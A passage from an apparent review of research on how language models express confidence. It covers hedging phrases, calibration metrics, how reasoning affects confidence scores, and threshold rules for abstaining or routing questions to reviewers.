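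Many of the weakeners combined two expressions of doubt, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's", so the figure for weakeners may exaggerate the effect of a single mild hedge. Participants relied on the milder "I believe it's" 64% of the time.

Further groups of 25 participants played 50 rounds in which they saw the whole answer, chose whether to rely on it or look it up, and then learned whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. When strengtheners always came with right answers and weakeners with wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In two other groups, the hedges were misleading in five of the first 20 rounds and calibrated in the last 30.

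| Misleading answers in the early rounds | Right choices, early rounds | Right choices, later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Right answers with weakeners | 66% | 98% |

Participants recovered fully from misplaced doubt but not from misplaced certainty. The size of the lasting effect is uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones.

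Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used real model explanations. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For the MMLU questions, this was the token probability of the chosen letter, and for the TriviaQA questions it was P(True). The table shows the AUROC of each:

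| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (mini version), TriviaQA | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers' estimates also had a much higher ECE than the model's confidence, and on the exam questions the readers mostly overestimated the model's accuracy. The default explanations therefore lost most of the information in the model's probabilities. The size of the loss depends on the questions, which the researchers chose to cover the range of model confidence as evenly as possible. An ordinary set would contain more high-confidence answers, which are harder to rank.

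In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three different lengths. More confident wording and longer explanations both raised the readers' estimates. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra text didn't help readers spot errors, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence.

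Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where a participant happened to see "not sure" with a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" with a medium one or "sure" with a high one. In these ratings, the participants' estimates came closer to the model's confidence, both in calibration and in how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones. But the participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. They were better at telling when the model was likely to be wrong, but lacked the knowledge to find the right answer.

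### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A reader could learn to interpret a model's odd use of "fairly certain" as long as the model always used it in the same way. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven datasets. They gave each phrase a value equal to its accuracy on one dataset's training questions, then applied these values to test questions from the same dataset and from the others. They also asked the models for a number from 0 to 100. These are the ECE values:

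| Model | Phrases, same dataset | Phrases, other datasets | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.101 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| Average of seven models | 0.082 | 0.177 | 0.166 |

The low error within a dataset doesn't show that the phrases are informative, because even phrases chosen at random would get fitted values close to the model's overall accuracy. The comparison with stated numbers also gives the phrases an advantage, because only their values were fitted to labelled questions. Even so, GPT-4o's unfitted numbers were better calibrated than its fitted phrases.

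On other datasets, the average error more than doubled. A phrase's accuracy mostly rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76, so "fairly certain" meant something different on hard questions than on easy ones. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) repeated the test with faithfulness as the standard. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave each phrase a value equal to the model's average sampling-based confidence in the sentences that contained it. For GPT-5, these values predicted confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets.

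Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But the values of its phrases differed little, with a standard deviation within a dataset of only about 8% of the mean. If every phrase stands for nearly the same confidence, the values can carry over well to a new dataset even though readers learn very little from the phrases.

The order of the phrases looked more stable in this study, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more for most models. Much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it chooses.

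It isn't clear whether newer models hedge more faithfully. Yona, Geva and Matias still describe language models as poor at conveying their uncertainty, but they cite the 2024 study of older GPT and Gemini models for this. They also cite later work in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better.

### Long answers with many claims

The faithfulness score for a long answer is an average over its claims, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose a biography makes ten unhedged claims. Every sample repeats nine of them, but 80% of the samples contradict the tenth. The score is 1 − 0.8/10 = 0.92, even though the biography gives no warning that the tenth claim is doubtful.

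Measuring confidence by contradiction can also overrate details that a model invents. If none of the other samples mention the subject of an invented detail, nothing contradicts the detail, so it gets a confidence of 1. This is unlikely with a one-line answer to a direct question but could happen often with free-form biographies. Asking a separate question about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did, avoids the problem but takes more computation.

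It can also be unclear which claims a hedge covers. "I believe she was born in Oslo and studied law" may express doubt about one fact or both. Liu and Cohan simplify matters by telling the models to use at most one hedge per sentence and by discarding sentences with more.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to attach a confidence score to every sentence. A second model then turns the scores into hedges and revises the text to read naturally. Developers can therefore change the hedging style without repeating the training.

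The training rewards scores that match the model's consistency across samples. The model also predicts how faithful its scores are. Suppose three of the four scores in a reply are close enough to the measured confidence, and the model predicted a faithfulness of 0.95. The reply's actual faithfulness is 0.75, so the accuracy of the prediction is 1 − (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.96. If the reply is more faithful than the average reply to the same question, the method multiplies its faithfulness advantage by 1 + 0.96. Among equally faithful replies, training therefore favours those whose faithfulness the model predicted best.

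Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report gains of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the improvement carried over to other tasks after training on a single dataset. Human judges preferred the resulting hedges to those of the strongest earlier method in 96% of comparisons. The judges considered qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, so the result doesn't show that the hedges would help readers spot errors.

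### Training models to hedge

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method that needs no reinforcement learning. They sample a model's answers, add hedges that reflect how much the answers vary, and fine-tune the model on the result. They aim to change how the model expresses its answers without changing how often it gives each one.

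The hedges in such training data can go out of date. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that if a model has since learned a fact, an old example that expresses doubt about it teaches false uncertainty. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because it can measure the model's consistency again as training proceeds.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reports that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's hedges did better than numerical statements of confidence and a sampling method on a set of factual questions.

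Other researchers train models to hedge according to correctness instead of consistency. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a fixed "uncertain" marker while working out an answer. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. If p is the chance of being right, using the marker raises the expected score when 3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p), which means p < 0.57. The rewards therefore define what the marker should mean, whereas ordinary hedges have no such definition.

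Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but better formatting may explain part of that gain, because the share of replies with a proper final answer line went from 59% to nearly 100%.

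## Experiments that compare answers with and without extended reasoning

Reasoning models often write out doubts and rejected alternatives before they answer, even when the answer contains no hedge. This text becomes part of the context for the answer, so it affects token probabilities, sampling agreement and stated confidence.

### How reasoning changes each channel

Suppose a model works through the same question many times. In 60% of its attempts the reasoning ends at answer A, and in 40% it ends at answer B. Once the text has reached a conclusion, the model gives that conclusion a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Its overall probability for A is an average over everything it might write first:

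P(A | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(A | question, reasoning), with the sum over all possible reasoning texts.

This gives 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. But a user who runs the model once and reads the answer's token probability gets 0.99, whichever answer the model gives. The uncertainty was about where the reasoning would lead, and the reasoning has settled that by the time the answer begins. The token probability then mostly measures how well the answer follows from the text before it.

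Sampling agreement recovers the 60–40 split if every sample includes fresh reasoning, though it still misses mistakes that every sample repeats. Stated confidence comes after the same text as the answer, but doubts expressed in that text can lower it. If the text treats B as a serious possibility before settling on A, the stated confidence might be 65%, though only experiments can show whether this happens.

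### Stated confidence in reasoning models

The main study of this question, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning versions from the same four families. It used 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA (Google queries with a single clear answer), and separate mathematical and non-mathematical sets from two hard multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Every model received the same instructions, which were to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and finally to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "Almost no chance (0.0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

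The researchers report that the reasoning model did better on every calibration metric in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for the non-reasoning GLM-4, and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.675. Accuracy was almost the same (82.4% and 81.4%), so better answers can't explain the difference. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than GLM-4 but still had the better ECE and AUROC.

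The three exceptions are all multiple-choice results in which the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues explain that these models usually stated 95% confidence, but dropped to 85% when the answer they had worked out wasn't among the options and they had to pick the closest one. The researchers call this an unearned advantage. The drop would still help a user, since not finding the worked-out answer among the options is a good sign of a mistake. The full results also contain a fourth exception, on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE (0.105) than the non-reasoning Qwen2.5 (0.094).

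The ten classes matter more than these exceptions. In another test, the models stated a plain probability instead. Each cell below gives the non-reasoning model's result first, then the reasoning model's.

| Models and questions | ECE, classes | ECE, plain number | AUROC, classes | AUROC, plain number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill, TriviaQA | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.735 → 0.806 |
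| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill, NonambigQA | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.720 → 0.749 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, TriviaQA | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.103 → 0.080 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.782 → 0.832 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, NonambigQA | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.643 → 0.721 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE 3.5 and EXAONE Deep, TriviaQA | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.163 → 0.133 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.688 → 0.841 |
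| EXAONE 3.5 and EXAONE Deep, NonambigQA | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.721 → 0.743 | 0.647 → 0.796 |

Over these six rows, reasoning lowers ECE by an average of 0.054 with classes but produces no average change with plain numbers. It raises AUROC by an average of 0.043 with classes and 0.100 with plain numbers. Reasoning therefore seems to make these models' confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but whether the scores also match the models' accuracy depends on how the prompt asks for them.

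The AUROC gain with classes also depends on the decoding method. These results use greedy decoding. When the researchers sampled from R1-Distill at its recommended temperature of 0.6, its AUROC on both datasets fell to about the level of Qwen2.5, though its ECE stayed clearly better.

### Removing parts of the reasoning

The reasoning models differ from their counterparts in training as well as in what they write, so Yoon and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning text within each model. They cut each reasoning text off at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and made the model answer at each point. They used the two factual datasets, where accuracy changes little as the reasoning gets longer. Calibration and ranking improved steadily in the reasoning models on nearly every metric. The non-reasoning models showed no consistent trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were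 best before they had written any reasoning.

Next, the researchers edited R1-Distill's reasoning and had the model state its confidence again. GPT-4.1 made two of the edits, one removing the hedges and the other removing everything that didn't lead directly to the final answer, such as backtracking and alternatives.

| Reasoning text | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
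|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the part about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without backtracking and alternatives | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing backtracking from the reasoning hurt calibration most. On TriviaQA, the model was slightly worse calibrated when it reasoned without backtracking than when it didn't reason at all. This makes sense if the model treats a one-sided argument as evidence for its conclusion. The model's explicit assessment of its confidence mattered much less, although the researchers had to add an opening sentence to make some of the models write one.

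Removing the hedges from the reasoning raised ECE but improved the ranking of answers by confidence. The model then gave almost every answer a confidence of 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right. GPT-4.1, which rewrote the reasoning, may have contributed to this result. In one published example, it changed "I don't recall any orders named Elephant from those countries" to a statement that there are no such orders. A rewriter that can answer the question itself can strengthen correct reasoning more than incorrect reasoning, which would help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

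Non-reasoning models also benefited from this style of text. When GLM-4 was given three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, so the gain doesn't require special training. Adding "Wait," to the end of reasoning models' text to make them continue did not reliably improve calibration further.

### Answer probability after reasoning

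Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, made the corresponding comparison for token probability in models that answer questions about images. They measured ranking by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. Each cell gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, then for the same model prompted to reason step by step, then for a version trained to reason.

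| Questions | Probability of the answer | Agreement among ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 → 0.231 → 0.120 | 0.525 → 0.264 → 0.223 |
| General knowledge about images | 0.525 → 0.241 → 0.110 | 0.436 → 0.478 → 0.502 |
| Expert exam questions | 0.450 → 0.123 → 0.357 | 0.107 → 0.434 → 0.455 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.432 → 0.219 → 0.011 | 0.345 → 0.684 → 0.767 |

On visual mathematics, the trained reasoning model was more accurate than the direct one (80% against 64%), but the probability of its answer was almost useless for finding its errors. Prompted reasoning lowered this measure's ranking score in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. It improved the score for sampling agreement in 12 of the 16, but lowered it for all four models on the pet-breed dataset, so agreement is less robust than Welch and colleagues suggest. Naming a breed from a photograph requires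 little reasoning, and the reasoning text may mainly add random variation.

Reasoning also improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 combinations, but usually worsened that of answer probability. Answer probability had the lowest ECE of the three channels tested in 13 of the 16 combinations before reasoning, but agreement did afterwards.

The third channel, a form of P(True), gave mixed results. With prompted reasoning, its ranking score for Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 0.473 to 0.557 on visual mathematics but fell from 0.709 to 0.314 on pet breeds. In this condition, the model also had to explain its confidence before saying yes or no, so the probability of "yes" could saturate in the same way as the answer's probability.

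To find the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 general-knowledge questions for which the model had mentioned its eventual answer while reasoning. They replaced every mention with a mask marker, kept the final answer unchanged and measured that answer's probability again. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.210.

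That is strong evidence that the answer's earlier appearance inflates its probability, at least on these questions. Answers that appeared more often in the reasoning also had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. Length doesn't explain the inflation, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence. The masking test is harder to interpret on visual mathematics because masking random tokens also did a lot of damage.

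All of this evidence comes from multimodal models, which can reach a conclusion in their reasoning while the image remains ambiguous. The closest text-only evidence is in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, which tested five models on three sets of mathematical word problems. All five reasoned before answering. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, appears to be another version of the same study. The last column uses the mean token probability over the whole response, including the reasoning.

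| Model and questions | Error rate | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, GSM8K | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, GSMHard | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, SVAMP | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 0.650 | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SVAMP | 0.173 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

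For Qwen3-8B, the ECE of the answer tokens equals the error rate on all three datasets, as happens when every answer has a probability of almost exactly 1. Llama shows nearly the same pattern. Saturation after reasoning is therefore not limited to questions about images. But the study has no condition without reasoning and its main results don't include AUROC, so it can't show that reasoning made the ranking worse.

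P(True) was hardly better for Qwen3-8B, with an ECE of 0.183 on GSMHard. The researchers usually asked the true-or-false question in a new prompt, but they also tried adding it to the end of the original response. This gave a similar ECE and reduced the extra tokens to process by 88%, which matters when the reasoning is long.

Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest ECE for Qwen3-8B on GSMHard, at 0.028. This method keeps the reasoning fixed, randomly switches off parts of the network on each of several runs, and measures how much the probabilities of the answer's tokens change. The researchers chose separately for each model and dataset how much of the network to switch off, but the simpler scores had no such adjustment.

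### Scores from the whole reasoning text

If the probabilities of the answer tokens no longer reflect the model's uncertainty, those of the reasoning tokens still might. In the mathematics study, the mean token probability over the whole response had a lower ECE than the probability of the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers conclude that small differences in token probability add up during the reasoning. For Llama on GSM8K, they also show that the running average of token probability gradually diverges between right and wrong responses.

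However, the ECE figures alone don't support this conclusion. A constant score of 0.954 would give Qwen3-8B ECEs of 0.004, 0.144 and 0.018 on the three datasets, almost the same as the 0.006, 0.144 and 0.017 in the table. The model's average score apparently stayed the same across the datasets, while its accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. Ordinary mathematical prose has an average token probability of about 0.95, and the model happened to be about that accurate on the two easier datasets.

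The same study found that a flexible increasing function, fitted to as few as 50 labelled questions, often removed most of the calibration error of the answer tokens. But when scores are saturated, the correction mostly lowers them to the model's accuracy on the questions used for fitting, so it depends on how hard those questions are. When the researchers fitted the function to Llama's answers on GSMHard and applied it to GSM8K, the ECE rose by 0.189. When they fitted it on GSM8K and applied it to GSMHard, the ECE fell by 0.209, because even a small reduction helps when the scores are much too high.

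A method called DeepConf looks for weak stretches in the reasoning instead of averaging over all of it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, start with a score for each token position, computed from the k most probable tokens there:

token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ ln(p_j), with the sum over those k tokens.

The score is high when one token dominates, because the alternatives have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a score of 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80. The score isn't a probability and can exceed 1. DeepConf averages it over a sliding window, such as 2,048 tokens, and then uses the lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages, or the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

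Fu and colleagues used these scores to choose which responses to count in a vote. For each competition problem, they drew 512 responses from a stored pool, kept the 10% with the highest confidence and weighted their votes by confidence. With confidence measured over the last 2,048 tokens, this method raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 82.3% with a plain vote to 87.4%. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT 2025, another competition. The researchers attribute such losses to confident mistakes. Weighting the votes without discarding any responses made almost no difference.

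Each competition has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to one or two problems. The researchers repeated the draw 64 times, which averages out chance differences in the responses drawn but doesn't add problems. DeepConf had a larger effect on computation. It stopped responses as soon as a window's confidence fell below a threshold, and so generated up to 84.7% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy or better.

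These results measure the accuracy of a vote, not calibration, and they don't show what the score detects. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) tested whether the score mainly detects long responses. Mallappa sampled 16 responses from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 problems from GSM8K. The AUROC values compare right and wrong responses to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect them.

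| Score | MATH500 AUROC | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window of token confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, with shorter responses ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone did as well as the confidence score or better, and with length removed the confidence score was no better than chance. This is partly because a longer text has more windows, so the confidence of its lowest window tends to be lower even if the model is equally confident throughout. Confidence drifts slowly from token to token. If it varied independently, averaging over 2,048 tokens would largely prevent this effect. When Mallappa increased the portion of each MATH500 response she examined from 2,048 tokens to 6,144, the confidence of the lowest window fell by an average of 0.74. When she shuffled the tokens of the same responses, it fell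 by only 0.15.

Removing the effect of length may also remove some real information. Confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait", and wrong responses contained more of these words per thousand tokens. If hesitation both lengthens a response and lowers its confidence, length and confidence overlap because they share a cause. Still, counting tokens provides most of this information without the probabilities.

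The audit shows that DeepConf needs to be compared with response length as a baseline. In Mallappa's simulations of early stopping, DeepConf's rule was also no better than sampling fewer responses with the same amount of compute. The audit doesn't show that DeepConf fails on the larger models and harder problems for which Fu and colleagues report gains. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, and 75% of the GSM8K responses that reached an answer were shorter than one window, so their score was the average over the whole text.

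### When more reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers

Some studies find that longer reasoning makes models more overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for answers with a confidence from 0 to 100, at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On average over five datasets, however, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence must also have risen, by about five points, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose more.

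Higher confidence worsened calibration where accuracy hardly improved. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, ECE rose by much more than accuracy did. Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. ECE on these questions equals the average stated confidence, which rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude.

This can mislead someone who reads a single confidence score, but it doesn't show that the ranking got worse. The study reports no AUROC, and confidence may have risen just as much on right answers. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. The two studies are compatible if the first doubts and alternatives help a model judge its answer, and further reasoning mostly adds arguments for it. The failure of "Wait," to improve calibration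 also supports this explanation.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, make a broader claim on weaker evidence. The models they tested read statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and guessed whether the panel's scientists had assigned each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. As Gemini 2.5 Flash used more reasoning tokens, it chose higher levels, and beyond a modest budget its accuracy stopped improving or declined. This task measures how well a model predicts experts' confidence in a claim, which may be only weakly related to its confidence in its own answers. Access to web search raised the best accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, but the models may have looked up the answers, since the published reports print the confidence level right after each statement.

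More recent models still lower their stated confidence too little on harder problems. Wang and colleagues tested their Brier-trained Qwen3-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Having a model review its reasoning sometimes improves calibration. Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning and the answer to a fresh copy of the model and asked for a new confidence estimate. A neutral request slightly raised the average ECE. Telling the copy to look for flaws lowered the average ECE, with the clearest gains for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, so the method needs testing on each model before use.

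### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also state its confidence before it starts to reason. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that the model can then only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, whereas after reasoning it can judge the answer it has produced. If it solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the ideal confidence beforehand is 0.6 every time. The ideal confidence afterwards is close to 1 for the six right answers and close to 0 for the four wrong ones, provided the text reveals which are which.

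Like Kadavath's P(IK), confidence stated beforehand therefore can't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it answers a problem. The target for the first number is the share of right answers among several attempts at the same problem. The target for the second is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Finlay and colleagues argue that each number needs its own kind of target. Their argument is stronger for the second number, because using the success rate there would teach the model to give all its answers to a problem the same confidence, right or wrong. For the first number, a target of 1 or 0 would only be noisier. With a squared penalty, the best number for a problem the model gets right 60% of the time would still be 0.6.

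Wang and colleagues prove a more general version of this last point and use it to justify a compromise. They fine-tune the model to state a single number after its answer, with a target halfway between the success rate and the grade. In the example, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. These targets separate right answers from wrong ones while keeping the average at 0.6, but they also teach the model to be less certain than it should be when the reasoning makes it obvious whether the answer is right.

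Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with versions that state only one number, all trained from the same model with the same method. For a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, CALIBER's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best single-number version. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest. It had the lowest ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA too, which the training didn't include.

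These are trained models, so the experiment doesn't show how an ordinary model's confidence changes as it reasons. Yoon and colleagues come closest to testing this by comparing R1-Distill with and without its reasoning. But the version without reasoning states its confidence in an immediate answer, not in whether it would succeed by reasoning. That confidence could correctly be low even if the model would assign a high probability to solving the problem with reasoning.

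## Studies of abstention, routing and human review

A system with a confidence estimate for an answer can show the answer, withhold it, pass the question to a stronger model or ask a person to check. The right choice depends on the confidence and on how serious a mistake would be.

### The threshold rule

In the earlier example, a right answer gained 1, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining gave 0, which led to a threshold of 0.8. If a wrong answer costs c instead and p is a calibrated confidence, showing the answer has an expected value of p − (1 − p)c. This is positive when

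p > c / (1 + c)

A cost of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a cost of 19 gives 0.95.

A system can also send questions to a reviewer, either a person or a stronger model. If the reviewer is right with probability r and each review carries a deduction of k, a review is worth r − (1 − r)c − k. Showing the model's answer is better than review only if p > r − k/(1 + c). With c = 4, r = 0.95 and k = 0.5, the system should show answers with p above 0.85 and send the rest to the reviewer. With k = 1, a review is worth less than abstaining, so the threshold returns to 0.8. r should be measured on questions the model is unsure about, because these are probably harder for the reviewer too.

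### Fitting the threshold to an overconfident score

As with channel B earlier, the rule fails if confidence is too high, even when the ranking is good. The 1,000 answers below are invented, and the last column assumes a cost of 4.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Total gain from answering at this level and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 95% | 300 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 85% | 375 |
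| 0.90 | 200 | 60% | 175 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 35% | −50 |

Every confidence is above 0.8, so the system answers every question and loses 50. A developer who grades a separate set of questions can see that only answers in the top two confidence groups are right more than 80% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.95 turns the loss into a gain of 375 without changing the model or its scores.

That threshold is best for only one cost. If c were 1, the best threshold would be 0.90. Rescaling the four values to 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.35 requires the same labelled questions, but the original rule then works for any cost. Both methods need enough labels. With 100 graded answers in the second group, its 85% accuracy has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so it is hard to distinguish from 80%. Kim and Kang found that a new prompt can also make the fitted threshold wrong.

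### A score based on the decisions

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, turn the threshold rule into a metric, the Behavioral Alignment Score. A threshold of t corresponds to a cost of t/(1 − t). They average the gain or loss from each answer over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The system answers only when t is at most p, so a right answer scores p and a wrong one scores

−∫ t/(1 − t) dt = p + ln(1 − p), with the integral from 0 to p.

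A wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. Always abstaining scores 0. Wu and colleagues prove that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

They tested the stated confidence of twelve models on SimpleQA, the medical exam questions in MedQA, and 60 AIME problems. These are five of the models:

| Model | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA BAS | MedQA ECE | MedQA BAS | AIME ECE | AIME BAS |
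|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.527 | −0.48 | 0.026 | 0.76 | 0.176 | 0.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.585 | −0.66 | 0.026 | 0.74 | 0.072 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.705 | −1.30 | 0.035 | 0.70 | 0.738 | −5.06 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.688 | −1.26 | 0.064 | 0.57 | 0.548 | −1.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.681 | −2.97 | 0.036 | 0.57 | 0.528 | −3.81 |

All twelve models scored below 0 on SimpleQA, so a user who relied on their stated confidence would, on average, have done better by accepting no answers at all. Llama and Mistral had almost the same ECE and AURC on SimpleQA, but Llama was nearly certain of more of its wrong answers, and its BAS was much worse.

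This sensitivity is also the metric's weak point. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes that a single wrong answer with near-certain confidence can dominate the score. At a confidence of exactly 1 the penalty is infinite, so evaluators have to cap the confidence values. A cap of 0.999 makes the penalty 5.9, and a cap of 0.99999 makes it 10.5. Models often state 100%, so the choice of cap could decide a comparison. A user who knows how heavily to weigh a mistake can avoid the problem by calculating the gain at that weight alone.

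Wu and colleagues also recalibrated the confidence scores on SimpleQA by fitting an increasing function to held-out questions. Llama's ECE fell from 0.681 to 0.015 and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. Llama was right on only 19.4% of the questions, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.194 would also produce a BAS of 0.02. The same calculation nearly reproduces the published results for Phi-4 and Grok-3 Mini. Recalibration made these models' confidence scores safe to use, but they were still little help in finding the right answers. Asking for three guesses, which needs no labels, raised Llama's BAS to −0.25 and hardly changed the ranking.

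### How many right answers abstention discards

Yona, Geva and Matias estimated how many right answers a model loses when it withholds answers to reduce errors. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, using data built to match a calibration chart from Nakkiran and colleagues. The simulated model had an AUROC of 0.71, and cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. Yona and colleagues found that most published AUROCs for realistic factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85, so the simulated value is near the lower end.

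The 5% seems to be a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, discarding 52% of the right answers leaves wrong answers on 5% of all questions, which is 12% of the answers the user sees. The last column shows the share of right answers lost, under the same assumption, when at most 5% of the answers shown may be wrong.

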